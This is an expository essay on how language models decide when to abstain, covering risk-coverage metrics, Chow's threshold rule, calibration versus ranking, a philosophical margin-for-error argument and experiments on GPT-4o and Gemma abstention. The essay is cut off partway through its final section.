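# Where language models' learned abstention fails, and what a reliable threshold costs in coverage

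## How selective prediction works: scores, thresholds and risk-coverage curves

A language model asked for the birthday of a little-known scientist may give a date or say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

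A model abstains when it declines to answer because its answer would probably be wrong. Selective prediction means pairing a model with a rule for withholding answers. C. K. Chow worked out the theory in papers of 1957 and 1970, and it underlies medical classifiers that pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Some writers also count refusals of harmful requests as abstention, as the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does, but these raise a different problem, since a model can be quite sure of an answer that it ought not to give. Abstention in the narrow sense depends on the probability η that the model's answer to a given question is right. A system can't observe η directly, so it uses a confidence score s as a proxy and answers when s exceeds a threshold τ.

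Anyone who wants to rely on such a system needs to know whether the decision goes wrong mostly on questions whose η lies close to the threshold, or also on questions where η is far above or below it. They also need to know how many questions the system must leave unanswered before anyone can guarantee an error rate on the rest.

### Coverage and two error rates

Suppose a model receives N questions, answers C of them correctly and E wrongly, and abstains on the remainder. Then:

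- coverage = (C + E) / N, the share of questions that the model answers;
- selective risk = E / (C + E), the share of wrong answers among the answers given;
- marginal error rate = E / N, the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer.

Selective risk is the probability of an error given that the system answered, while the marginal error rate is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. The marginal error rate therefore equals coverage times selective risk. Coverage and selective risk are the standard pair of measures, and Geifman and El-Yaniv use them in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Traub, Bungert and colleagues call the marginal error rate "generalized risk" in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Selective risk matters to a patient who has received a diagnosis from the system, while the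 marginal error rate matters to a hospital that counts undetected mistakes per thousand cases.

A system that answers 20% of questions and gets a quarter of those wrong has an error rate of 25% among its released answers, but a marginal error rate of 5% over all questions. Conformal abstention, a way of setting the threshold from labelled examples, can limit the marginal rate, but Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that this is not a limit on the error rate among released answers.

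None of these numbers is enough on its own to rank two systems. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has the lower marginal error rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has the higher accuracy over all questions (72% against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers, on 5% of questions. Even withholding answers at random lowers the marginal error rate, although it doesn't make a model any better at choosing which questions to answer.

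### Ten questions and a moving threshold

The table uses invented numbers for ten questions, each with an answer and a confidence score, sorted from highest score to lowest. Each row gives the three rates for a system that answers every question down to that row and abstains on the rest.

| Rank | Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Marginal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
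| 2 | 0.94 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | wrong | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.86 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.71 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.62 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.50 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.35 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

With the threshold at 0.85, the system answers four of the ten questions, one of them wrongly. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 adds two right answers, so coverage rises to 60% and selective risk falls from 25% to 17%. Lowering it again to 0.40 adds one right answer and one wrong one, which returns selective risk to 25%. Selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold comes down, while the marginal error rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, can only stay level or rise.

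The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Here, the risk is zero up to 20% coverage, jumps to a third, falls to a sixth at 60%, and then rises unevenly to 40%, the model's error rate when it answers everything. With thousands of questions, the jumps are smaller and the curve for a useful score mostly rises.

The usual summary is the area under this curve, or AURC; a lower area is better. For a finite set of questions, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it as the plain average of the selective risks at each step:

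AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where R_i is the selective risk when the system answers only the i questions with the highest scores. The ten values in the table average 0.222. A perfect score, one that put all six right answers on top, would bring the area down to 0.113. It could not reach zero, because the four wrong answers still have to come in somewhere. A score unrelated to correctness would give about 0.40. The area therefore mixes the quality of the score with the accuracy of the model underneath. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), one can read it as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the coverage at random.

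Traub and colleagues object that this average gives too much weight to errors with high scores. In the example, the wrong answer at rank 3 enters eight of the ten averages, often with a small denominator, and alone produces 64% of the area. Moving it up to rank 1 would raise the AURC from 0.222 to 0.372 without adding any mistakes. They propose using the area under the marginal error rate instead. Averaged the same way, that area would rise only from 0.15 to 0.17 in the example. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, changing the measure substantially changed the ranking of the scores on five. Luo and colleagues see the heavy weight as a merit, because an answer with a high score stays in the selected set as the threshold rises, so an error there raises the error rate at almost every threshold. That is a fair defence for someone who plans to run at low coverage. For someone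 who already knows which coverage they need, the error rate at that point on the curve is more useful than the area.

### Chow's rule

The right height for the threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Terven and colleagues use a scoring rule that pays 1 − τ points for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. If the answer is right with probability η, the expected payment for answering is

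η(1 − τ) + (1 − η)(−τ) = η − τ.

Abstaining scores 0, and answering is better exactly when η exceeds τ, which is Chow's rule. A wrong decision, either answering with η below τ or abstaining with η above it, has an expected loss equal to the distance between η and τ. At τ = 0.85, answering a question with η = 0.80 loses 0.05 points on average, and answering one with η = 0.10 loses 0.75.

Chow's rule asks less of the confidence score than it may seem to. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the point with a threshold of 0.8: once it is clear that the probability lies above 0.8, the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96. A score can be badly off and do no harm, provided that it falls on the correct side. (Noise in a score most easily pushes a question across the line when η is already close to it, which is the reason for expecting errors to gather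 there.)

Other scoring rules come to the same thing after a change of scale. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, pay 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention, and deduct a penalty L for a wrong answer. That rule favours answering when η exceeds L/(1 + L), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, evidently a slip.)

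Plain accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. The threshold therefore drops to zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer must have a positive probability of being correct. For example, a random birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing one has an expected score of about 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining.

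The two rules favor different strategies on the ten questions. Answering all ten gives an accuracy of 60%, while answering only the five with scores above 0.75 gives 40%, or four correct out of ten. Under the rule with τ = 0.75, the ten answers earn 6 × 0.25 − 4 × 0.75 = −1.5 points and the five earn 4 × 0.25 − 0.75 = 0.25 points.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets over three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit.

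Under Terven and colleagues' rule with an error penalty, the average score per question equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ). It is positive only if the share of given answers that are correct exceeds τ. Kalai and colleagues stated the scores for answering and abstaining in the prompt and ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

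### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its values match how often answers are right, so that about 70% of answers scored 0.7 are right. It ranks well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The common measure of ranking is the ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the ten-question example, the right answer scores higher in 19 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.79.

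Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction, and two simple cases support this. If a model is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer a score of 0.6, the scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to answer. A threshold below 0.6 releases every answer, a threshold above it releases none, and the AUC is 0.5. If the same model instead gave every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95, the ranking would be perfect, and a threshold of 0.97 would release all the right answers and no others. But the scores would be badly calibrated, and someone who read them as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.75 would release every wrong answer too.

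The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), combines the two properties. It is 0.24 for the model that always reports 0.6 and 0.36 for the perfect ranker. Lower is better, so the Brier score rates the constant 0.6 above the perfect ranking, even though a constant score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Terven and colleagues warn, for a related reason, that a better Brier score does not by itself show better calibration.

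Poor calibration can often be fixed by using a few hundred labelled questions to fit a curve that maps scores to observed frequencies of correct answers. If the curve is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of the answers and leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. Fixing poor ranking requires a more informative score. Even a calibrated score can be far from η on individual questions. The model that always reports 0.6 may have η = 0.95 on some questions and 0.10 on others. With a threshold of 0.5, Chow's rule applied to this score answers them all, including those where η is far below the threshold, even though the score passes every test of calibration.

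### Where the score comes from and where the decision falls

The simplest score is the answer's probability, which the model already computes as it writes. It can be the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), an average of them, or the smallest. Its weakness is that the probability is spread over the many ways of phrasing the same fact.

P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues studied in 2022, is the probability a model assigns to "True" when a follow-up prompt shows it a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. Terven and colleagues subtract the model's raw output (logit) for the next token "False" from its logit for "True" to get z, then convert z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). To calibrate this probability, they fit two constants, α and β, on 500 labelled examples and replace z with αz + β.

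Stated confidence is a number the model writes out, such as "80%". It requires no access to the model's internals, but it is often too high.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes how widely they are spread across the groups. If the model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, entropy is high, which is a reason to abstain. The measure does not detect a misconception that the model repeats in every sample.

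Hidden-state probes are small classifiers that predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Unlike P(True) in its raw form, they must be trained on labelled answers.

Some scores are computed before the model answers, and others are computed from its answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds on mathematics problems, using the small model Qwen3-4B, which had to either solve each problem or hand it to a stronger system. They measured these decisions by macro-F1, which averages an accuracy-like score for each of the two choices and has a maximum of 1. Without extra training, scores based on the question alone reached 0.57 at best. The smallest token probability in one written answer reached 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy over five answers 0.75. Using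 an answer therefore improved the decisions a great deal, but using five added little. The ranking may well differ for factual questions such as birthdays, which involve no intermediate steps that could go wrong.

With any score, the decision to abstain can be made outside the model or by the model itself. With an external threshold, the model always produces an answer, and a separate rule withholds it if the score is too low. With learned abstention, the model is trained to write "I don't know" itself. Some methods combine the two. For example, Luo and colleagues train a model to state confidences that rank its answers well, but keep the threshold outside the model.

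Zhang and colleagues point out that an external threshold can be changed after training, so a single model yields a whole risk-coverage curve, whereas a model with learned abstention typically yields one point. They therefore compare the two at matched coverage, setting the external threshold so that both systems answer the same share of questions. Learned abstention also leaves less to inspect, because the model outputs an answer or an "I don't know" without a visible score s or threshold τ. Only experiments can establish whether anything inside the model functions as either.

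## Why wrong decisions should gather near the threshold

Chow's rule compares η with τ, but a real system can only compare its score s with τ. Its decision on a question can then be wrong only if

|s − η| ≥ |η − τ|,

that is, only if the score misses η by at least the distance between η and the threshold. The proof takes one line for each way of going wrong:

- If η < τ and the system answers, then s > τ > η, so s − η > τ − η.
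- If η > τ and the system abstains, then s ≤ τ < η, so η − s ≥ η − τ.

The inequality holds for any score, even a useless one. To predict where wrong decisions lie, we also have to assume that small errors in the score are common and large ones are rare. Decisions should then often be wrong when η is close to τ, and rarely when it is far from τ.

Suppose τ = 0.75 and the score equals η plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.10. The system should abstain on a question with η = 0.70, but it answers if the error exceeds 0.05, half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time. Each of these wrong decisions loses 0.05 points on average, the distance between η and τ. With η = 0.55, the error has to exceed two standard deviations, which happens 2% of the time and loses 0.20 points on average.

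| η | Distance from τ | Chance of a wrong decision | Loss per wrong decision | Expected loss per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.01 | 46% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 31% | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 16% | 0.10 | 0.016 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.3% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.0004 |

The chance of a wrong decision approaches one half at the threshold. The expected loss peaks about 0.075 away from it, because mistakes closer to the threshold cause almost no loss.

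If the values of η were spread evenly between 0 and 1, this system would decide wrongly on about 8% of questions. About 79% of its wrong decisions would fall within 0.10 of the threshold and 98% within 0.20, but those within 0.10 would account for only about 52% of the total loss.

These shares depend on the mix of questions. Suppose a test contains 20 questions with η = 0.70 and 980 with η = 0.55. The same system would wrongly answer about 6 of the 20 and about 22 of the 980, so most of its wrong decisions would lie 0.20 from the threshold. The noise argument predicts a high rate of wrong decisions near τ, but whether most wrong decisions lie there also depends on how many questions are near τ.

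### A bound on the loss, and the margin condition

Suppose that the score is never off by more than ε. A wrong decision then requires η to lie within ε of τ, and it costs |η − τ|, which is at most ε. So

expected loss per question ≤ ε × P(|η − τ| ≤ ε).

If ε = 0.10 and η is evenly spread, a fifth of the questions could be decided wrongly, and the bound is 0.02 points per question.

Normally distributed errors have no such ceiling, but the expected loss is still at most the average size of the score error, because the loss from a wrong decision never exceeds the score error that caused it. This bound is loose. In the example with normal noise, the score is off by 0.08 on average, but the average loss is only 0.005 because most score errors don't change the decision.

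To get a tighter bound, one has to limit how many questions lie near the threshold. Herbei and Wegkamp did this in *Classification with Reject Option* (2006). In terms of η and τ, their margin condition requires constants C and α ≥ 0 such that

P(|η − τ| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

(They treat problems with two labels, where the system abstains when the probability of one label is between two thresholds, d and 1 − d. In terms of the chance of being correct, these become a single threshold at 1 − d.) With α = 0, the condition excludes nothing. With α = 1, the share of questions within t of the threshold must shrink at least in proportion to t, as it does when η is evenly spread. With a large α, almost no questions fall close to the threshold.

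Under the condition, the bound becomes C·ε^(1+α). With α = 1, halving the score error cuts the bound to a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.005 in the example. Better scores reduce both the loss from each wrong decision and the number of questions on which one can happen.

For scores without a fixed error limit, one can split the loss at some distance δ from the threshold τ. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) does this for ordinary classification, where the system must always choose a label, and the same split works for abstention. Wrong decisions within δ of τ add at most C·δ^(1+α) to the average loss per question, a bound that depends on where the questions lie. Wrong decisions beyond δ require a score error larger than δ, so the loss they add can't exceed what such large errors contribute to the average score error. The paper also shows that, under the margin condition, the excess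 error of rules that plug in an estimate for η can shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

Nobody observes η, so for a language model the margin condition is an assumption about a particular set of questions. It would easily hold for a quiz on facts that the model has either memorised or never met, where η is mostly close to 0 or 1. Such a quiz would also contain few questions on which a small score error could cause a wrong decision, so any remaining wrong decisions would mostly lie far from the threshold. The assumption would be much less safe for a set of problems chosen to match the model's ability.

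### Williamson's margin for error

Philosophers have reached a related conclusion without any statistics. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that people can be in a mental state without being in a position to know that they are in it. His example is someone who wakes up freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, and who spends the whole morning considering whether she feels cold. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, divides the morning into milliseconds and lays out the argument as four claims that cannot all be true:

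1. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
2. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next moment.
3. She feels cold at dawn.
4. She does not feel cold at noon.

Applied one millisecond at a time, the first three claims imply that the person still feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth. The last two claims are part of the story, so one of the first two must be false. Williamson keeps the second, the margin-for-error principle, and rejects the first, which philosophers call luminosity.

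Srinivasan derives the principle from two premises. The first is a safety condition, that a person knows something only if she doesn't believe it falsely in any sufficiently similar case. The second is an empirical claim, that someone who believes something in one situation is disposed to believe it in a very similar one. At the last moment when the woman feels cold, her belief that she feels cold is true. But a millisecond later she no longer feels cold, and she could easily have gone on believing that she did. Her true belief is therefore unsafe, so it isn't knowledge.

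Srinivasan notes that the argument doesn't depend on "cold" being vague. It works just as well if being in the state means having at least 100 units of some sensation and the person has exactly 100. A confidence threshold is a similar case. Suppose a model judges that its confidence is above 0.75 when it is 0.751, but is disposed to reach the same verdict at 0.749. Its verdict is true but isn't knowledge. A system that answered only when it knew its confidence exceeded τ would have to leave a margin above τ, and would abstain on some questions that it should answer under Chow's rule. Williamson and Srinivasan write about people, and applying their argument to abstention is an inference from it.

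Adding a second check would require a second margin. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, describes three positions in a row: well above the threshold, just above it, and below it. Someone at one position can't rule out being at a neighbouring one. A person well above the threshold knows that she is above it, because the only other position she can't rule out is also above it. But she doesn't know that she knows, because she might be just above the threshold, where she couldn't rule out being below it. If the two positions she can't rule out are equally likely, the probability on her own evidence that she knows is one half. Williamson brings that probability arbitrarily close to zero by adding indistinguishable copies of the middle position.

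The main objection, in Berker's *Luminosity Regained* (2008), is that Williamson has to assume that a state and a person's beliefs about it can differ radically even under ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would grant. If the feeling and the belief are tied together, the belief ends exactly when the feeling does, so there is no false belief in a similar case to make the true one unsafe. Williamson answers by extending the safety condition from belief to confidence: knowledge also requires that the person isn't almost as confident of the same thing in a similar case where it is false. Berker then imagines someone whose confidence that she feels cold falls in exact step with how cold she feels, and drops below the level needed for belief just as she stops feeling cold. Her beliefs seem as reliable as they could be, yet under the stricter condition she doesn't know, at the boundary,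 that she feels cold.

Srinivasan replies that confidence of this kind is not especially reliable. She compares it to the confidence of Henry, who is always as confident that a glass is at least half full as the glass is full. When the glass is a fifth full, he is 20% confident, although anyone can see that it isn't half full. Henrietta is a far better judge. As a glass drains, her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until shortly before the halfway point, then climbs steeply to reach 80% exactly at half. She believes the glass is at least half empty once she is 80% confident. But an instant earlier she was 79% confident of something false, and might have acted on it. Srinivasan concludes from this that Henrietta doesn't know the glass is half empty when it is exactly half empty. She accepts that the argument wouldn't apply to a creature whose confidence jumped at exactly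 the right point, and Berker concedes that physical systems rarely behave like that.

An external threshold comes close to such a jump. A program that compares a stored number s with τ switches from abstaining to answering at exactly τ, so it is perfectly reliable about whether s exceeds τ. It has no such access to η, so the argument still applies to η. With learned abstention, even the comparison between s and τ may be gradual, and how gradual it is has to be measured for each model.

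The principle may also have exceptions that don't involve jumps. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that it doesn't follow when the relevant quantity has the same value in every close case. If η stayed at 0.76 under every rewording of a question, no similar case would fall below 0.75 and make a correct verdict unsafe.

Williamson's principle predicts errors less precisely than the noise argument does. It doesn't specify how often errors occur or how wide the margin is, and it treats a correct decision at 0.751 as a failure to know, although that decision carries no penalty under Chow's rule. It does give a reason to expect that if a model had better access to its own confidence, the unreliable zone around its threshold would narrow but not disappear.

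### Wrong decisions and wrong answers

A decision to answer can be right even when the answer is wrong. With τ = 0.75, a perfect rule answers every question with η = 0.90, and 10% of those answers are wrong. If the answered questions have η spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, 12.5% of the answers are wrong even though every decision to answer was right, and more than a third of the wrong answers come from questions with η at least 0.10 above the threshold.

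A wrong decision can also produce a correct answer, as when a model answers at η = 0.10 and guesses correctly. Abstaining at η = 0.60 is the right decision, even though an answer would more likely have been right than wrong. Confident false answers are therefore weak evidence of wrong decisions far from τ until someone estimates η for those questions, for example by grouping them into bands of similar confidence.

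The distinction also depends on how the probability η is defined. A model that samples its answers may give a different birthday each time, and η can be the share of samples that are right. If the model always gives the same birthday, then with full information η is 1 if that date is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every wrong answer is then a wrong decision, as far from the threshold as possible. η can again take intermediate values if it is defined as the share of right answers among questions that look alike on some limited information, such as the model's internal activations. Two experimenters who use different information can therefore place the same mistake at different distances from τ.

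### What would cause wrong decisions far from the threshold

A biased score can cause wrong decisions far from the threshold. If s is always 0.25 too high and τ = 0.75, the system wrongly answers every question with η between 0.50 and 0.75, however far η is from the threshold, and correctly abstains below 0.50. With normal noise added, it wrongly answers 69% of questions with η = 0.55, compared with 2% without the bias. Recalibrating on labelled questions removes a bias like this, as long as the later questions resemble the labelled ones.

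Poor ranking is harder to repair. The calibrated model that always reports 0.6 is the extreme case, because any threshold makes it answer either every question or none, however far each question's η is from τ.

The model may also fail to apply the threshold. Suppose a prompt asks it to answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.90, but it answers whenever its confidence exceeds 0.50. Even if its confidence equals η exactly, it will answer every question between 0.50 and 0.90 when it should abstain. The inequality between |s − η| and |η − τ| doesn't rule out these errors, because it assumes that the model decides by comparing s with τ. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a milder version in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, where one extra percentage point of confidence offset a threshold increase of only about 0.66 points.

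Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give a fuller list of sources. They compare a system's accuracy at each level of coverage with the accuracy of a perfect ordering, which accepts all the right answers before any wrong one. If six of ten answers are right, a perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy up to 60% coverage. A system with one wrong answer among its first four has 75% accuracy at 40% coverage, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the system's two lowest-scored answers are wrong, the gap at 80% coverage is zero, because even a perfect ordering must accept two wrong answers at that coverage.

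They trace the gap to five sources. The last column of the table sorts these by their effect on decisions.

| Source | What goes wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The question doesn't determine the right answer | None; η itself is lower |
| Approximation error | The model is too limited to find the best answer | None directly; η is lower |
| Ranking error | The score places low-η questions above high-η ones | At any distance from τ |
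| Statistical noise | A finite sample gives an inexact threshold or error rate | Mostly close to τ |
| Optimisation error and distribution shift | Training falls short, or new questions differ from the old ones | Possibly far from τ |

Rabanser and Papernot present the sum of these terms as an upper bound on the gap, but the inequality fails as printed. A counterexample is a classifier that always predicts label 1, on inputs where label 1 is correct with probability 0.2. Its accuracy is 0.2 whichever inputs it accepts, while their perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 at 20% coverage, so the gap is 0.8. Their formula for Bayes noise gives only 0.2, and the ranking and approximation terms are both zero. The approximation term is zero because it compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance of label 1, which are equal here. The list is still useful for naming sources of error.

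The ranking term is the average η of the questions that a perfect ranking by η would accept, minus the average η of those that the score accepts. Wrong decisions therefore add more to it when η is further from the threshold, much as they do to the loss under Chow's rule. Suppose that, at 50% coverage, the score accepts questions with η = 0.30 in place of an equal number with η = 0.90. If the questions wrongly accepted make up 2% of all questions, accuracy among the answers given falls by 2.4 percentage points. If the same number of questions with η = 0.74 replace questions with η = 0.76, it falls by only 0.08 points.

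Their experiments support the distinction between bias and ranking. On image data, temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one fitted constant, improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap the most. They report the same pattern for Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions. With three or more options, temperature scaling can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. In one of their examples, two inputs with confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 move to 0.411 and 0.428. Such swaps need finely matched logits, so they have little effect on the overall ranking.

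The evidence on Bayes noise in language models is less convincing. Rabanser and Papernot measured the area between Gemma's curve and the perfect-ordering curve on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The area was 0.107 on the full set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, and they attribute the difference to noise in the questions. But they sorted the questions by how far people and language models agreed, and disagreement can also come from gaps in what the model learned. A question with one correct option needn't be ambiguous, so the large area in the noisiest quarter may come from poor ranking.

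They also describe a direct test for poor ranking, which trains a small second network to predict the first one's mistakes from its internal features. If the second network does this better than the first one's own confidence, the confidence score is missing available information about which answers are right. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the second network found much information that was missing from plain confidence scores, but little that was missing from the averaged networks' scores. A probe trained on a language model's activations could similarly pick out questions with high scores and low η, which adjusting the threshold would not separate from the rest.

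## Whether a model compares its confidence with a threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to infer the hidden confidence and threshold behind learned abstention. They fitted a curve to models' decisions, then changed each one separately. If a model compares its confidence with a threshold, it should abstain less when its confidence rises and more when the threshold rises. Experiments so far support the first prediction much better than the second.

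### GPT-4o's implicit threshold

The team turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test. For example, a question about the 2010 winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award offers Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first chose one of the four options on each of 1,000 questions and got 63.7% right. Its confidence s was the probability it gave its chosen option, after temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 other questions.

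GPT-4o then received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question did have one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them.

The team measured confidence before giving the model the option to abstain because adding that option to a prompt shifts the probabilities of the others. A confidence score taken from the same prompt would partly measure the decision it is meant to explain, the decision about whether to abstain.

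To describe the decisions, the team fitted a logistic curve. In the notation used here,

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(τ − s)/w)),

where τ is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time and w is the policy temperature. With w near zero, the curve is a step: the model abstains on everything below τ and answers everything above it. With a large w, abstention declines slowly as confidence rises. (The full model also includes the question's difficulty, which added little.)

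For GPT-4o, τ came out at about 77% and w at about 20 percentage points. The curve then gives these chances of abstaining:

- at 57% confidence, 73%;
- at 77% confidence, 50%;
- at 97% confidence, 27%.

The curve puts abstention at 24% even when confidence is 100%. Confidence would have to rise by about 88 points for abstention to fall from 90% to 10%, but the probability of the best of four options can only vary between 25% and 100%, a range of 75 points. In the earlier example with normal noise of 10 points, the system decided wrongly on about 2% of questions 20 points from the threshold. If 77% were the right threshold for GPT-4o, it would decide wrongly on 27% of questions at that distance.

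Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstention far better than the other variables tested, including difficulty, the wording of the question and how well retrieved text matched it. Its standardised effect was about ten times as large as theirs. But confidence was still a weak predictor, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Pseudo-R² measures how much a predictor improves the fit over a constant abstention rate. With a constant rate, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to GPT-4o's actual decisions is about 50%, and adding confidence raises it to about 54%.

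The gain in accuracy was also small. GPT-4o abstained on more than half the questions, which raised its accuracy from 63.7% overall to 69.1% on the questions it answered. The fitted coefficients imply that the confidence scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If scores with that spread were calibrated, the most confident 43% of answers would be right about 80% of the time. The paper also reports an AUC of 0.90 for these scores, which would imply even higher accuracy.

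Kumaran and colleagues describe the wide curve as a soft, probabilistic rule. But GPT-4o's choice to abstain was not random, because they ran it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The 27% is better read as the share of questions at 97% confidence on which it abstained. Something other than the measured confidence separated those questions from the other 73%. A sharp threshold on some other quantity would produce the same curve if the difference between that quantity and s had a standard deviation of about 37 points, nearly twice the spread of s itself.

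A second kind of confidence may explain part of the difference. Each model also rated how likely its own answer was to be right. This stated confidence was worse than the answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it improved the prediction of abstention in all four models tested: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. The prompt may explain another part, because it told GPT-4o to check whether the correct answer was missing, which is a different task from judging whether its own choice is right.

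### Steering Gemma's confidence

Confidence and abstention might be correlated because both depend on something else, such as how familiar a name is. To test whether confidence affects abstention, the team changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B while it answered. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and on the other 25 the two probabilities were closer. They subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activations on 500 other questions.

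Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

The team then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each possible route, to find out how steering produced this change. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The direct effect that remains after accounting for both routes is another 39% of the total. The shares add up to more than 100% because the curve is not linear.

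The 67.1% figure is less informative than it looks because the analysis explains Gemma's decision with a quantity that already determines it. Under greedy decoding, Gemma abstains exactly when the abstention option is more probable than every real answer. The analysis measures the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between the probability of abstaining and that of the most probable real answer. The steering direction has a similar weakness, since the team also used that gap to choose the questions from which it derived the direction. Adding the direction might raise Gemma's general confidence, or it might mainly make the abstention option less likely.

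The accuracy results give some support to the idea that steering acts on confidence. At the strongest low-confidence setting, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, compared with 53.7% when steering made it answer 93%. The questions it kept answering were somewhat easier for it, as we would expect if steering acts on confidence. The difference is small, but Gemma's confidence was already a poor predictor of correctness, with an AUC of 0.62. The team also trained probes on the activations just before the answer and found no further information about correctness that predicted abstention. Gemma could compare its confidence with a threshold perfectly and still make many wrong decisions about whether to answer, because its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones well.

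### Telling GPT-4o where the threshold is

In the last phase, the prompt included a threshold from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. GPT-4o had to silently judge how likely its answer was to be right, then give the answer if that probability exceeded the threshold, or output "5" to ask for help if it didn't.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch when the stated threshold equalled its confidence. In percentage points, GPT-4o's fitted switching point was instead

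1.80 × s − 97.6,

with a policy temperature of 31 points. At 80% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was about 46%. The table gives the fitted chance of abstaining for nine combinations, calculated from these figures.

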